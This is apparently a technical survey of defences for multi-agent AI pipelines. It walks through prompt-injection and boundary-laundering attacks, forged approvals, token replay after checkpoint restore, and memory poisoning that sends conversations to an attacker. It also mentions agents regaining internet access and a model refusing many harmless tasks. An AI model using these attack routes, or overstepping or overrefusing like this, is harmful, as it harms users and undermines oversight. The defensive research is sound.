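A reviewer can tell that the outage message came from a log only if the software recorded its source. Tracing the source is harder when several agents share the job. Suppose one agent reads the log, a second writes the diagnosis and a third posts it in Slack. The third agent receives only the diagnosis, not the log. The diagnosis may contain the API key, or an instruction that an attacker typed into the service, and its wording may not show where either came from.

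### How a message loses its origin

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) was an early demonstration that an injected instruction can copy itself from one agent to the next. A bad output can also spread without copying itself, because agents constantly summarise each other's work and a summary tends to leave out where its information came from.

*Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) studied claims of authorisation, such as a note that a manager has approved a refund. In ordinary handoffs, agents kept the claim but weakened or dropped the warning that nobody had verified it. Models reviewing the action then approved risky requests much more often. Rewording the messages to restore the warning helped inconsistently across models and sometimes led to too many refusals.

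How a message reaches an agent also affects how much the agent trusts it. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), agents adopted a forged report in 102 of 120 cases (85%) when it arrived as the result of a sub-agent's work, but in only 18 of 39 (46%) when a byte-identical copy arrived as a message from a peer. Delegation did no harm when the sub-agent was as strong a model as the agent in charge. The attack also failed in a code repository, where one search was enough to check the claim. The paper's explanation is that an agent that delegates the reading has nothing prompting it to check the original, though it could. An experiment could test this by forcing or forbidding one such check.

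Labels can lose their value in the same way. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) describes a memory system that gives less weight to claims from less trusted sources. A coding assistant using it rejected a false claim from the web that a project had changed its database. When the same claim came through a trusted tool, the assistant accepted it every time. When the claim kept its original web label, the assistant never accepted it. The low weight also made the assistant ignore a correct update that arrived through an untrusted channel.

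### Separate channels for instructions and data

A *typed message* has fixed fields, such as a claim, its source, who may read it and whether anyone has verified it. Software fills in the source and the verification status, so an agent cannot drop them while summarising. *Silence Is Endorsement* recommends binding the status to the claim in this way and checking that it is still attached after every handoff.

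A message between agents must also keep the instruction separate from the material it applies to. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* shows why with three agents, each protected by CaMeL, which keeps an agent's planning model from reading what its tools return. A user asks the agent in charge, the orchestrator, to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. The orchestrator gets the applicants' details from a database agent and passes the summary to a notification agent. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address.

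The database agent and the orchestrator both follow their original plans. But the orchestrator sends the notification agent one piece of text, "Send this summary to Julie via Slack", followed by the summary. The notification agent treats all of it as its user's request, so its planning model reads the planted instruction in the summary and adds a step that emails the data to the attacker. This is *boundary laundering*, in which untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction by passing from one agent to another.

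The paper also proves that securing every agent separately cannot guarantee control-flow integrity for a team of agents. The proof covers any team that has a tool returning untrusted data and in which any agent can use one tool's result in its next call. An agent with that tool can put the result into an instruction to an agent below it. If it has no agent below it, it can return the result to the agent above, which can put it into its next instruction. Either way, some user request will let untrusted text shape an agent's plan.

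Multi-CaMeL, the paper's remedy, gives each call between agents two channels. In simplified form, the request to the notification agent becomes:

```
notification_agent(
    message="Send the summary to the recipient on Slack.",
    variables={"recipient": "Julie", "summary": summary},
)
```

The notification agent's planning model reads the message but never the contents of the variables. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output and carries the variables' labels over to the receiving agent.

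To test this, the researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among two to four specialist agents under an orchestrator and ran 949 attacked cases on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that succeeded against CaMeL in each agent used boundary laundering. The drop from 0.2% to 0.0% is small, and AgentDojo's attacks target single agents, so the proof is a better reason than the measurement to adopt the separate channels.

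Most of the lost work came from putting CaMeL in each agent, but the separate channels usually cost something more:

| Model | Benign utility without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5, without the tasks it refused | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |

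Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because the simulated accounts looked like a test of prompt injection, so its row covers only the other 45. The trend still suggests that stronger planning models handle the restriction better.

Most failures came from fixing the plan in advance, as with CaMeL for a single agent. In some, a sub-agent could not find records for the requested dates and returned records for nearby dates instead. The agent above it then continued with the wrong data.

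The guarantee covers only hierarchies in which each agent takes requests from a single agent above it. If agents share a memory or message each other as equals, there may be no clear call where software can separate the channels. The tests also applied no policies to data, so an attacker could still have influenced a value such as a recipient's address.

### Permissions for one task

Even an agent that receives only trusted instructions may have more access than its job needs. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys systems that give an agent part of its user's authority for one task, often as a signed token that lists what the agent may do. In some of these systems, an agent can give a sub-agent a narrower token but cannot create a broader one. The agent that writes the outage diagnosis could then let a sub-agent read the log without letting it post in Slack.

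Each handoff needs its own permission. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent allowed to read a document is not automatically allowed to share it with another agent or send it outside the company. Permissions also need to end when the reason for them ends. A sub-agent may keep working after the agent above it has changed the plan, and a message may still be queued after a manager has withdrawn approval. One system in the survey can cancel a single delegation and let a shared agent keep its access if another valid chain of authority leads to it.

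### A policy the acting agent checks for itself

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the agent that reviews actions is compromised. In its pipeline, a supervisor written in ordinary code passed each task to a researcher, then to a reviewer that could approve or refuse it, and finally to an executor that acted on a database of 1,000 email records.

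Safin and colleagues tested each combination of attack and defence on 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, covering 13 types of action. They ran each task with three random seeds, giving 180 trials per combination. In the first attack, they replaced the reviewer with a routine that forged an approval for every task. The attacker also held the secret key that the pipeline used to sign approvals.

As a defence, the executor required a signed, single-use token valid for one task. It also looked up the proposed action in a policy, regardless of the reviewer's decision. These two checks reduced the share of unsafe actions it carried out from 100% to zero, and it still completed all the safe tasks.

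Another test, run with a single seed, tried each check separately. The token alone stopped nothing, while the policy alone worked as well as both together. A valid signature proves only that someone with the key issued the approval, and in this test the attacker had the key. Tokens should still stop an attacker without the key from forging an approval or reusing an old one, but Safin and colleagues did not test this.

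The fall to 0% depends on having the right policy. In the main tests, the policy copied the researchers' labels for which tasks were safe, so the tests showed that the executor enforced a correct policy but did not test whether it could recognise an unsafe action itself. Safin and colleagues then repeated the tests with a handwritten list of permitted actions and the resources each could access. The list did not use the labels but agreed with them on all 60 tasks, and again no unsafe action got through. However, the same group wrote both the tasks and the list, and a company writing rules for work it has not yet seen will probably make some mistakes.

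The policy is hard to manipulate because it checks only the proposed action and the resources involved, not the text other agents wrote. For the same reason, it would not detect the API key in a permitted Slack post, and neither would a sandbox.

### The reviewing agent and its filter

In their second attack, Safin and colleagues left the reviewer intact and planted a document that claimed the task already had approval and included a confidence score. The reviewer, which ran on a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, approved no unsafe tasks. But with the token and policy checks on, the forged approval also led it to block 49.1% of the safe tasks. The checks could not prevent this because they can only stop actions that the reviewer has approved.

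Adding a filter before the reviewer cut the share of wrongly blocked tasks from 49.1% to 7.4%. The filter was another call to the same model, and it removed only claims that someone had already checked or approved the task. It caught the forged approval in 97.2% of the attacked trials and removed nothing from clean documents.

| Forged approval in a document, token and policy on | Without filter | With filter |
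|---|---|---|
| Safe tasks wrongly blocked | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Unsafe tasks the reviewer approved | 0% | 4.2% |
| Unsafe tasks the executor carried out | 0% | 0% |

The reviewer made a few wrong approvals, probably because it now had no obvious forgery to reject and had to judge the tasks themselves. The policy stopped all of these wrong approvals, which is a good reason to put a fixed rule after a reviewing model.

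The size of the filter's benefit is uncertain because results without it varied widely between the three seeds, giving a 95% interval of 28% to 70% for wrongly blocked tasks. The forged approval was also blatant. A subtler one might get past the filter, but it would not affect the policy, which does not use the document as input.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) offers some evidence from 14 types of attack on a larger system of six agents. Four defences built into the system's structure together cut the success rate of injections from 31.2% to 4.2%.

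### Messages from another company's agents

Signatures prove even less when the sender belongs to another organisation. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) points out that a compromised system can sign a record of something that never happened, or leave out the part that would raise doubts. The signature will be valid in both cases. A signature helps establish who sent the record and whether anyone changed it later.

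Some systems calculate a trust score from an agent's behaviour. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that such a score loses its meaning between companies, because each judges behaviour by its own norms. The receiving company could ask for the evidence behind the score, but the other company might then have to hand over private conversation logs. It is safer to treat an outside agent's message as untrusted data and check any resulting action against the receiving company's own policy.

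### Risk labels on a graph of messages

A policy that checks each action in isolation cannot detect that a Slack post contains material from a log handled two agents earlier in the pipeline. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a graph of the whole task. The nodes are subtasks, messages, tool calls and agent states, and the edges record which nodes fed into which.

SafeFlow has seven labels. Two mark protected sources, namely sensitive data and credentials. Four mark risky actions: sending data outside, running code, running privileged commands and destroying data. The last marks attempts to override the agents' instructions. When one agent passes on, rewrites or summarises a message, the labels go with it. Consider a request to read a configuration file, extract a login token and email it to an outside address:

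1. The first agent reads the file, which has the labels for sensitive data and credentials.
2. The second agent rewrites the extracted text, and the labels carry over.
3. The third agent prepares the email, which adds the label for sending data outside.
4. SafeFlow holds the email, finds a path from a credential to an outside address, and discards it.

SafeFlow waits for the whole path before deciding whether to release an action, as Cordon does for a single agent. A language model finds the evidence for the labels, and fixed rules make the decision. The model cannot remove a label or approve a release.

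Dai and colleagues tested 440 harmful tasks from four benchmarks:

| Setup | Harmful tasks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 69.3% |
| GuardAgent, the best of three other defences | 27.5% |
| SafeFlow | 12.7% |
| SafeFlow, with only three of the seven labels passing between agents | 22.8% |
| SafeFlow, against attacks designed to hide the path | 22.7% |

The fourth row is the best evidence for carrying labels between agents, because the rest of the system stayed the same. The comparison with GuardAgent is weaker evidence because GuardAgent judged the prompt and the next action, while SafeFlow also used the messages between agents. Many of the harmful tasks are also easier to recognise than the outage leak. In the example above, the user names both the credential and the outside address in the request.

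SafeFlow completed about 91% of harmless tasks, compared with 95% without a defence. It added 3.7 model calls and 8.8 seconds to the average harmful task. Dai and colleagues do not report the delay for harmless tasks. Adding more labels lowered attack success further, to 8.9% with 14 labels, but raised the false alarm rate from 5.9% to 7.4%.

SafeFlow fails if the graph has a gap. If the software does not record that one agent's message led to another's, SafeFlow treats them as a harmless read and an unrelated email. It also fails if the model does not classify sensitive data as sensitive at the source. In the outage case, someone has to make sure the log is classified as sensitive. The default rule would then probably block a harmless diagnosis too, as a context label does.

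### Finding and treating an infected agent

Besides checking messages and actions, a builder may want to find the agent that is spreading the bad output. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attacking agents, which the attacker controls directly, from infected agents, which gave good answers at first and changed after talking to others. Removing only the attackers is not enough. In the paper's tests, leaving the infected agents in place raised attack success after three rounds of messages by 11% for attacks using poisoned memories and 30% for those using malicious tools, compared with treating both kinds of agent.

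INFA-GUARD converts every message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each agent, it combines the latest reply, the change since the previous reply and the average of all replies so far. A graph neural network, which classifies each member of a network partly from its neighbours, then estimates the probability that each agent is an attacker and the probability that it is infected.

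INFA-GUARD uses the layout of the network to help correct these estimates, since an agent can be infected only by agents that send it messages. If an agent looks infected but none of its neighbours looks suspicious, INFA-GUARD checks how far the agent is from a known attacker and whether its probability of infection is rising. If the agent is more than two links away and the probability shows no clear rise, INFA-GUARD treats the detection as a false alarm. Otherwise, it infers that it missed a source and marks the most suspicious neighbour.

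INFA-GUARD then replaces each attacker with a copy of the agent least likely to be an attacker. It keeps the infected agents, but a language model rewrites their replies to remove the harmful content before the next round. An earlier system, G-Safeguard, removes suspicious parts of the network instead, which can also stop useful messages.

Zhou and colleagues measured the share of agents that gave a wrong or malicious answer after three rounds, which differs from the share of attacks that succeed:

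| Attack and agents' model | No defence | Best other defence | INFA-GUARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading prompts (CSQA quiz), GPT-4o-mini | 59.3% | 26.9% | 23.3% |
| Poisoned memory, GPT-4o-mini | 38.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% |
| Malicious tools, GPT-4o-mini | 67.5% | 12.0% | 2.1% |
| Misleading prompts (CSQA quiz), Qwen3-235B | 79.3% | 26.3% | 13.4% |
| Poisoned memory, Qwen3-235B | 44.0% | 13.3% | 8.7% |
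| Malicious tools, Qwen3-235B | 14.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% |

The defence did better than the others in most tests, though AgentSafe beat it on malicious tools with Qwen3. The detector also worked on larger networks without retraining. With 50 agents, 9.2% gave bad answers after three rounds, compared with 17.3% without a defence. The defence used only 7.2% more input tokens and 9.3% more output tokens.

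INFA-GUARD has to observe at least one round of messages before it can detect anything. This delay is acceptable in a debate about a quiz question, where the agents vote at the end. In the outage pipeline, the third agent could post the key during the first round, so the software would have to hold that agent's actions until the detector had run. The detector was also trained on synthetic attacks with known labels, and an attacker who knew how it worked could try to make an infected agent sound like its neighbours.

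### Label creep across a network

Labels that follow messages between agents also build up, and the layout of the network affects how fast. Gregory and colleagues simulated this with random tasks of 20 tool calls divided among the agents. Some calls introduced a sensitive label, and any agent that received or forwarded labelled material kept the label for the rest of the task. The researchers measured *utility loss* as the share of tool calls that introduced the label or ran under it, since a policy might block those calls.

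Density, the share of possible links between agents that exist, best predicted utility loss. Across nine layouts, the rank correlation between the two was −0.96, so denser networks almost always lost less utility. In a star, every message between two specialists passes through an orchestrator, which picks up the labels of everything it forwards and spreads them to the other agents. In a mesh, every agent can write directly to every other, so no third agent picks up the message's label.

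| Layout | Extra utility loss with five specialists and four sensitive calls | Links with five specialists | Links with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | About 5 percentage points | 5 | 20 |
| Ring | About 3 percentage points | 5 | 20 |
| Mesh | None | 10 | 190 |

The extra loss is relative to a network with exactly the direct links the task needs. Adding agents reduced the total loss because each had a separate context, but a mesh of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 links to watch, which grows with the square of n. Sparser random networks may be a compromise. Gregory and colleagues mention one type that should need 70% fewer links than a mesh, but the five-agent example they tested had seven of the ten possible links, only 30% fewer than a mesh.

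Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents also reduced the total loss in every layout. For the outage team, this would mean letting only one agent read logs and other confidential records. No layout removed the loss entirely, because some calls need the sensitive data. The team would still need a safe way to relax labels for those calls.

The simulation used no language model, so it could run ten million simulated tasks on each layout and change one feature at a time, which would be far too expensive with real agents. The results show what follows from the labelling rules if agents pass on material as the simulation assumes. They can't show how often a real agent would forward a secret, whether the blocked calls would have mattered, or how well anyone could monitor 190 links. The simulation also assumes that every link takes the same effort to monitor, although a link that carries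 only dates needs much less attention than one that carries free text.

The simulation assumes that the orchestrator in a star reads everything it forwards and so picks up every label. With separate channels like those in multi-CaMeL, the orchestrator's planning model could avoid this by passing on a labelled variable without reading it, and the label would stay with the variable. A star might then lose much less than the simulation predicts and still have few links to watch, but this would need testing with real agents.

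## Undoing what got through

Suppose every check fails and the third agent on the outage team posts the API key in Slack. Deleting the message, even within seconds, is only a small part of the repair, because a reader may already have copied the key and the agents may have saved it elsewhere.

### The repair procedure

The company should take six steps:

1. Stop the agent, its sub-agents, its scheduled tasks and any actions still in the queue. Keep the logs and the sandbox as evidence.
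2. Revoke credentials. These include the agent's own Slack token and every secret it exposed, even if nobody seems to have used them.
3. Trace what the output touched. Copies of the key may be in the summary, the note on how to fix the outage, the agents' memory and the logs of other services.
4. Restore what can be restored, such as the earlier version of the note.
5. Compensate for the rest, for example by refunding a customer whom someone charged using the key.
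6. Tell the people affected, including the engineers in the channel, the service that issued the key and any customers whose data it exposed.

The order of these steps is flexible. The company should warn people who can protect themselves without waiting for the tracing to finish. Cancelling the key also stops every legitimate program that uses it, which could prolong the outage, so the company needs a quick way to issue a replacement.

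Tracing should come before any restart. OpenAI resumed its July evaluations too early, and its agents regained internet access within days. An auditing tool such as NeuroTaint can help with tracing but misses some flows, so someone should also search for the key itself.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends preparing and testing a rollback procedure rather than relying on an informal instruction to restore an earlier prompt. Its list of things to save includes the old configuration, tool versions and the steps for converting stored memory. The advice concerns an agent's updates to itself, but a company rebuilding an agent after an incident needs the same things.

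### Memory, workflows and the outside world

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, distinguish three kinds of rollback:

| What needs repair | What the repair does | Outage example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's context and memory | Removes a stored fact or reverses a change to it | The agent has saved a wrong diagnosis |
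| A half-finished workflow | Reverses or makes up for the completed steps | The agent has opened a ticket but not assigned it |
| The outside world | Undoes an effect that has already happened | Other people have received the key |

Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey have any rollback mechanism, while 269 deal with retrieving stored information. The 27 include all three kinds of rollback, which Ding and colleagues do not count separately, but they describe rollback of outside effects as "rarer still". They call their collection a map of the field rather than a census, so the proportions are rough, but the gap is large.

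Undoing a mistaken action is difficult partly because the software must have already saved what led to it and how to reverse it. Common benchmarks give developers little reason to keep these records, because they score whether an action was correct, not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong one.

Restoring one part of an agent's state can leave other parts broken. *Crab* (Wu, Chang et al., 2026) gives the example of a system that restores an agent's chat history but misses the changes the agent made in the operating system. Saving the whole sandbox after every turn captures both, but adds too much overhead when many agents share a machine. *DeltaBox* (Dong, He et al., 2026) reports that existing methods take hundreds of milliseconds to seconds for each save or restore. That delay is negligible for a single repair after an incident, but it adds up if the software saves a copy at every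 step.

### Restoring files

Chen and colleagues compared Cordon, which stages an agent's changes before committing them, with ordinary Git commands. They scripted five tasks in which an agent takes a bad step, rolled the step back, and checked whether the task could continue. No language model was involved, so differences between model runs could not affect the results, which cover 15 trials for each method:

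| Method | Median rollback time | Median time for the whole test | Median file differences left | Trials that could continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 179 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 100 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 100 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 111 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Git restore and Git reset left so much behind because they ignore untracked files, such as new files the agent has created. Adding Git clean removes those files, but the combination still failed on the task where the bad step had changed file permissions. Cordon took less than a tenth of a second longer over the whole test, including the bad step and the final check, because it does more bookkeeping in advance. That delay is acceptable for a complete restoration.

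However, Cordon's changes were still in a staged copy, which it could discard. The 4.17 milliseconds is the time it takes to cancel a change before it is committed. After a commit, other people may have built on the agent's work, and even restoring the old files perfectly can destroy what they added.

Waghmare and Sufi tested this with four small text files. An agent edited each file, someone else made a later edit, and the researchers then tried three ways of removing the agent's edit:

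| Recovery method | Later edit in a different paragraph | Later edit on the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole saved file | Erased the later edit | Erased the later edit |
| Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Left the file for a person to fix | Left the file for a person to fix |
| Merge the versions | Removed the agent's edit and kept the later one | Left the file for a person to fix |

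The result was the same for all four files. Databases have the same problem. When Waghmare and Sufi deleted a table that an agent had created, they also lost a row that someone had added later. The database then matched its original state exactly, so it would have passed a check that only compared it with the old copy.

A safer way to undo a changed database value is to restore the old value only if nobody has changed the record since the agent did. In tests, this method restored the value when someone had edited a different row, and left the record alone when someone had edited the same one. The tests made changes one at a time, so they do not cover the case where a colleague saves a new edit during the repair.

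### The Swedish television season

In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*, a month before its premiere. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) relayed a report in the newspaper Aftonbladet, whose sources said the production company had given an AI agent access to the server holding the finished season, and that the agent had deleted the whole project, hundreds of days of work. TV4 confirmed a technical breakdown but said it knew nothing about an agent.

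The broadcaster, TV4, later denied that AI was involved. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4's investigation found human error had caused the deletion, and that its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said a backup had failed. TV4 was investigating its own production, but its findings are better evidence than anonymous sources, so the case should not count as a known agent failure.

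The raw footage survived, so the producers could edit the season again, but they lost the finished edit and the launch moved to 2027. A company whose agents work on valuable files should back up finished work as well as source material, and practise restoring both. It should also keep at least one copy that the agent's credentials cannot delete, since an agent with access to the original and every backup can destroy them all.

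### Compensating actions

The standard method for organising compensating actions comes from *Sagas*, a 1987 paper by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem about long-running database tasks. A *saga* is a series of steps, each with its own compensating action. If T₁ to Tₖ have succeeded and the next step fails, the software runs the compensating actions in reverse order:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ, Cₖ, …, C₂, C₁.

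Suppose an agent books a flight and a hotel, then cannot find a rental car. It cancels the hotel and then the flight. Another guest may have failed to get the room in the meantime, so the cancellations do not restore things exactly as they were.

Kang and colleagues describe two language-model systems that use related ideas. SagaLLM prepares compensating actions when it builds the workflow and runs them in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS divides its work into limited transactions and keeps a stack of its actions, which a separate undo agent can reverse. A severity score determines whether each transaction stands.

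Preparing compensations in advance gives a builder a chance to notice actions that have none. But SagaLLM relies on a language model to generate the recovery logic, and that logic may be wrong. STRATUS has a record of what actually happened, but it still cannot undo an irreversible action.

Kang and colleagues also tested a simplified version of SagaLLM's approach on customer service tasks. It raised the average task score in seven of 18 combinations of model and business, but cut it from 0.455 to 0.211 in another. The scores measure how much work was completed, not whether mistakes were repaired, and the simplified version may have performed differently from SagaLLM itself.

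*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) makes compensation part of the original permission. A policy that allows an agent to make a booking must also specify how to cancel it, and it authorises the cancellation if the conditions for the booking no longer hold. This helps with repairs because the company has just revoked the agent's credentials, so another program or a person needs permission to make them.

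According to the same paper, some effects have no compensating action, and agents working at the same time make compensation harder. If one agent reserves a room by mistake and another moves a meeting into it, cancelling the reservation leaves the meeting without a room. The software has to check for such later uses before it runs the compensating action.

### When a restored agent repeats an action

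Many agent frameworks let an operator return an agent to an earlier checkpoint and rerun it from there. This resets the agent's memory to that point but does not undo its actions in the outside world, so the agent may repeat something it has already done.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that makes up a reference number and sends $500 to Bob. The agent then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls, which sends a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The framework restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent pays Bob again with a new reference number, so the bank treats this as a separate payment.

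An ordinary program repeats a request with the same reference number, so banks can normally recognise the duplicate. A language model writes the request afresh and may choose a different number, even with settings meant to remove randomness. In a test with a simulated bank, the agent paid twice in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. This small test of one agent shows that double payment can happen, but not how common it is.

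A restore can also bring back permission that the agent has already used. Suppose a manager gives an agent a single-use token to delete one customer's data. After the deletion, a malicious employee restores the agent to its state from when it received the token and tells it to delete another customer's data. In the tests, this worked both times when the server checked only the token's signature. A server that kept a record of used tokens rejected every attempt. Credentials therefore have to be revoked at the service that accepts them, because a restore can bring back a copy that was deleted from the agent.

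ACRFence, the proposed defence, would record every irreversible action outside the agent. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new call with the record:

| New call after the restore | Proposed response |
|---|---|
| The same payment with a new reference number | Return the recorded reply without paying again |
| A payment to someone else | Block it, show the earlier record, and require an explicit new branch of the task |
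| An attempt to reuse a spent credential | Warn the agent before it makes the call |

Zheng and colleagues tested the attacks but had not built the defence. The comparison could mistake an intended second payment of $500 to Bob for a repeat, or miss a repeat that an attacker has disguised as something new. A builder can avoid some of these judgements by having ordinary software create the reference number and store it outside the checkpoint. This works when the software can identify a retry of the same step, but not when the restored agent makes a different plan.

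Frameworks can also repeat actions when no language model is involved. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested five frameworks with scripted programs. According to its documentation, CrewAI would resume without repeating completed work, but the tested version repeated completed actions after a restore. LangGraph avoided repeats after a pause for approval but not after a crash.

Approvals could also fail when several processes resumed the same paused action at once. Nearly all of them carried it out, so one approval could release several payments. Khan fixed this with a gate that lets one process claim the approval and refuses the others. A company that relies on human approval should test this case, because the approval record may look correct even when the payment went out more than once.

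### Cleaning memory and configuration

A bad output can return through a file even after the company has cleared the agent's context and replaced its credentials. Many agents load memory, configuration files and lists of scheduled tasks at the start of a session. If one of these files contains a malicious instruction, a fresh agent will read it.

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, propose a defence with different rules for different files:

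| Kind of file | Rule |
|---|---|
| Core identity and security settings | The agent cannot change them, and updates need a trusted route outside the running system |
| Notes for the current task | Write access expires, and the notes cannot grant permissions or specify future tool calls |
| Long-term memory | The agent proposes entries, but ordinary software decides which to accept |
| Ordinary working files | The agent can write them, but cannot load a tainted file while it has high-risk permissions |

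An entry can be saved to trusted memory only if it fits a fixed format, comes from an allowed source, and stays within limits on its scope, authority and lifetime. A delivery date could pass these checks, but a free-form instruction to email every future report to a new address could not.

The defence counts a file as tainted if it came from an attacker or another outside source, or if the model wrote it after reading untrusted text. The rule for working files is

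tainted file + loading it into the model + high-risk permissions ⇒ refuse.

A small program may still check a tainted file if it returns only a limited result, such as an error code. When the agent has to read an untrusted email or web page, the software then restricts high-risk actions, much as a context label does.

The model is not allowed to clear its own taint label. If it were, a malicious note might lead it to rewrite the note as a summary and declare the summary safe. Clearing the label is a form of endorsement and requires something outside the model, such as a strict format check, a verified signature or a person's approval.

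Zha and Wang prove that malicious text that has been saved and reloaded cannot drive a high-risk action. The proof assumes that the software controls every reload and every high-risk action, and that labels survive restarts. A single plugin that reads files outside this control would break the guarantee. In tests on one agent framework, the defence blocked all the attacks they had demonstrated. They report that ordinary work continued but give no completion rates, and such cautious labels could block much of that work.

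These rules help most if they are in place before an incident. Afterwards, the company has to find the bad entry and everything the agent derived from it. Ding and colleagues warn that deleting an entry often leaves copies in summaries and search indexes. Restoring the whole memory from an earlier date removes those copies, but also everything useful the agent has saved since.

Uyar's *Selective revocation and replay post compromise recovery of explicit persisted state* tests a more precise method. The software records which earlier memory entries each new entry came from. Once someone identifies a bad entry, the software revokes everything derived from it and repeats only the affected writes. If it cannot repeat them safely, it restores an earlier copy of the memory. In scripted tests of explicit attacks, this was the only one of five methods that stopped every remaining attack while keeping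 some of the stored information the test measured. The method starts from a list of suspicious entries, so any bad entry the investigators miss can stay in memory, along with whatever the agent derived from it.

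## Adding up cost and coverage

No defence covers every way an agent can do harm, and each one costs money, reduces the number of tasks the agent completes, or takes up people's time. Builders therefore have to judge the defences together, by which harms still get through and how much work the checks create.

### Which defence stops what

The table below compares the main defences against five harms. "Stops" means that the defence reliably blocks the harm if the builder has set it up correctly and the stated condition holds. "Limits" means that the defence blocks some cases or reduces the damage. The entries are judgements based on how each defence works, not test results.

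| Defence | Secret sent out | Destructive command | Spread to another agent | Poisoned memory | False text shown to a user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Limits where it can go | Limits damage to writable files | Limits shared files and services | Limits it if each task starts fresh | Misses |
| Rules on tool calls | Limits the recipients | Stops forbidden calls | Limits which agents it can contact | Limits writes to memory | Misses |
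| Labels | Stops it if the source has the right label | Stops it if outside text caused it | Limits it if labels travel with messages | Limits what a bad entry can trigger | Misses |
| Quarantine | Limits it, but an attacker may change the recipient | Stops injected commands | Stops injected instructions if agents use separate channels | Limits it if the planner never reads the entry | Misses |
| Holding and review | Limits it if the reviewer notices | Limits it if the reviewer notices | Limits it if messages also wait | Limits it if memory writes also wait | Misses |
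| Repair | Limits use of the secret | Limits the loss if a backup exists | Limits further spread | Limits it to entries nobody has traced | Limits the harm through a correction |

The last column is the weakest. For example, a wrong diagnosis caused by a false log entry involves no forbidden action. A label could show the engineers that the diagnosis relies on text from strangers, but somebody would still have to check the diagnosis against the server.

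Some of the stronger measures also help only when outside text caused the harm. Quarantine, for example, does not help when a planning model misinterprets "clean up old branches". A builder who worries mainly about accidents should give more weight to sandboxes, staging and backups.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven real attacks on products such as Copilot, Claude Code and ChatGPT, and finds a failure of information-flow control in all of them. Its summary lists excessive permissions in six and human error in two. The researchers chose the cases to support their argument, so the counts are not reliable rates, but they suggest that a set of defences without control on data flow has a serious gap.

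One of the eleven attacks belongs in two columns of the table. A malicious document or website planted an instruction in the memory of ChatGPT's macOS app, and the app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker in the URLs of invisible images. Blocking the images would have stopped the leak but left the instruction in memory. Protecting the memory would have stopped the attack from persisting, but an injection could still have leaked the current conversation.

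### Progent's rules on tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a list of rules. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent gathers more information. Ordinary code enforces the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows.

In their example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice:

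1. The initial rules allow only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack. The model proposes rules that allow the agent to read emails and post in Slack.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model restricts the Slack rule to that recipient.
4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call.

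A solver, a program that checks whether logical conditions can hold, compares each new set of rules with the old one. Progent applies a change automatically if it only removes permissions, as in step 3. A change that adds permissions, as in step 2, needs approval. The set of permitted calls therefore can't grow unless someone agrees, even if an attacker deceives the model that writes the rules.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% with little change in useful work. However, every expansion in that test was approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver's guarantee therefore did not contribute to the result, which mostly shows that the model wrote sensible rules. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the changes were expansions, so the review took fairly little work.

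Progent does not cover harm done by text alone. It also misses tools built into the agent when it is installed the easiest way, as a proxy between the agent and its tools.

### Scores from the same tests

Published scores are hard to compare because research groups use different models and scoring. Hempel and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 11.5% for Progent on AgentDojo, far above the 1.0% reported by its developers, Shi and colleagues. Hempel's group used GPT-4.1, while Shi's used GPT-4o. Shi's group also left out two travel attacks that only steer the agent towards a particular hotel, and corrected a Slack attack that AgentDojo counted as successful even when Progent blocked it. In Hempel's test, the success rate was highest in the travel environment, at 17.9%, but it was still 7.6–10.8% in the other three, so the missing travel attacks explain only part of the gap.

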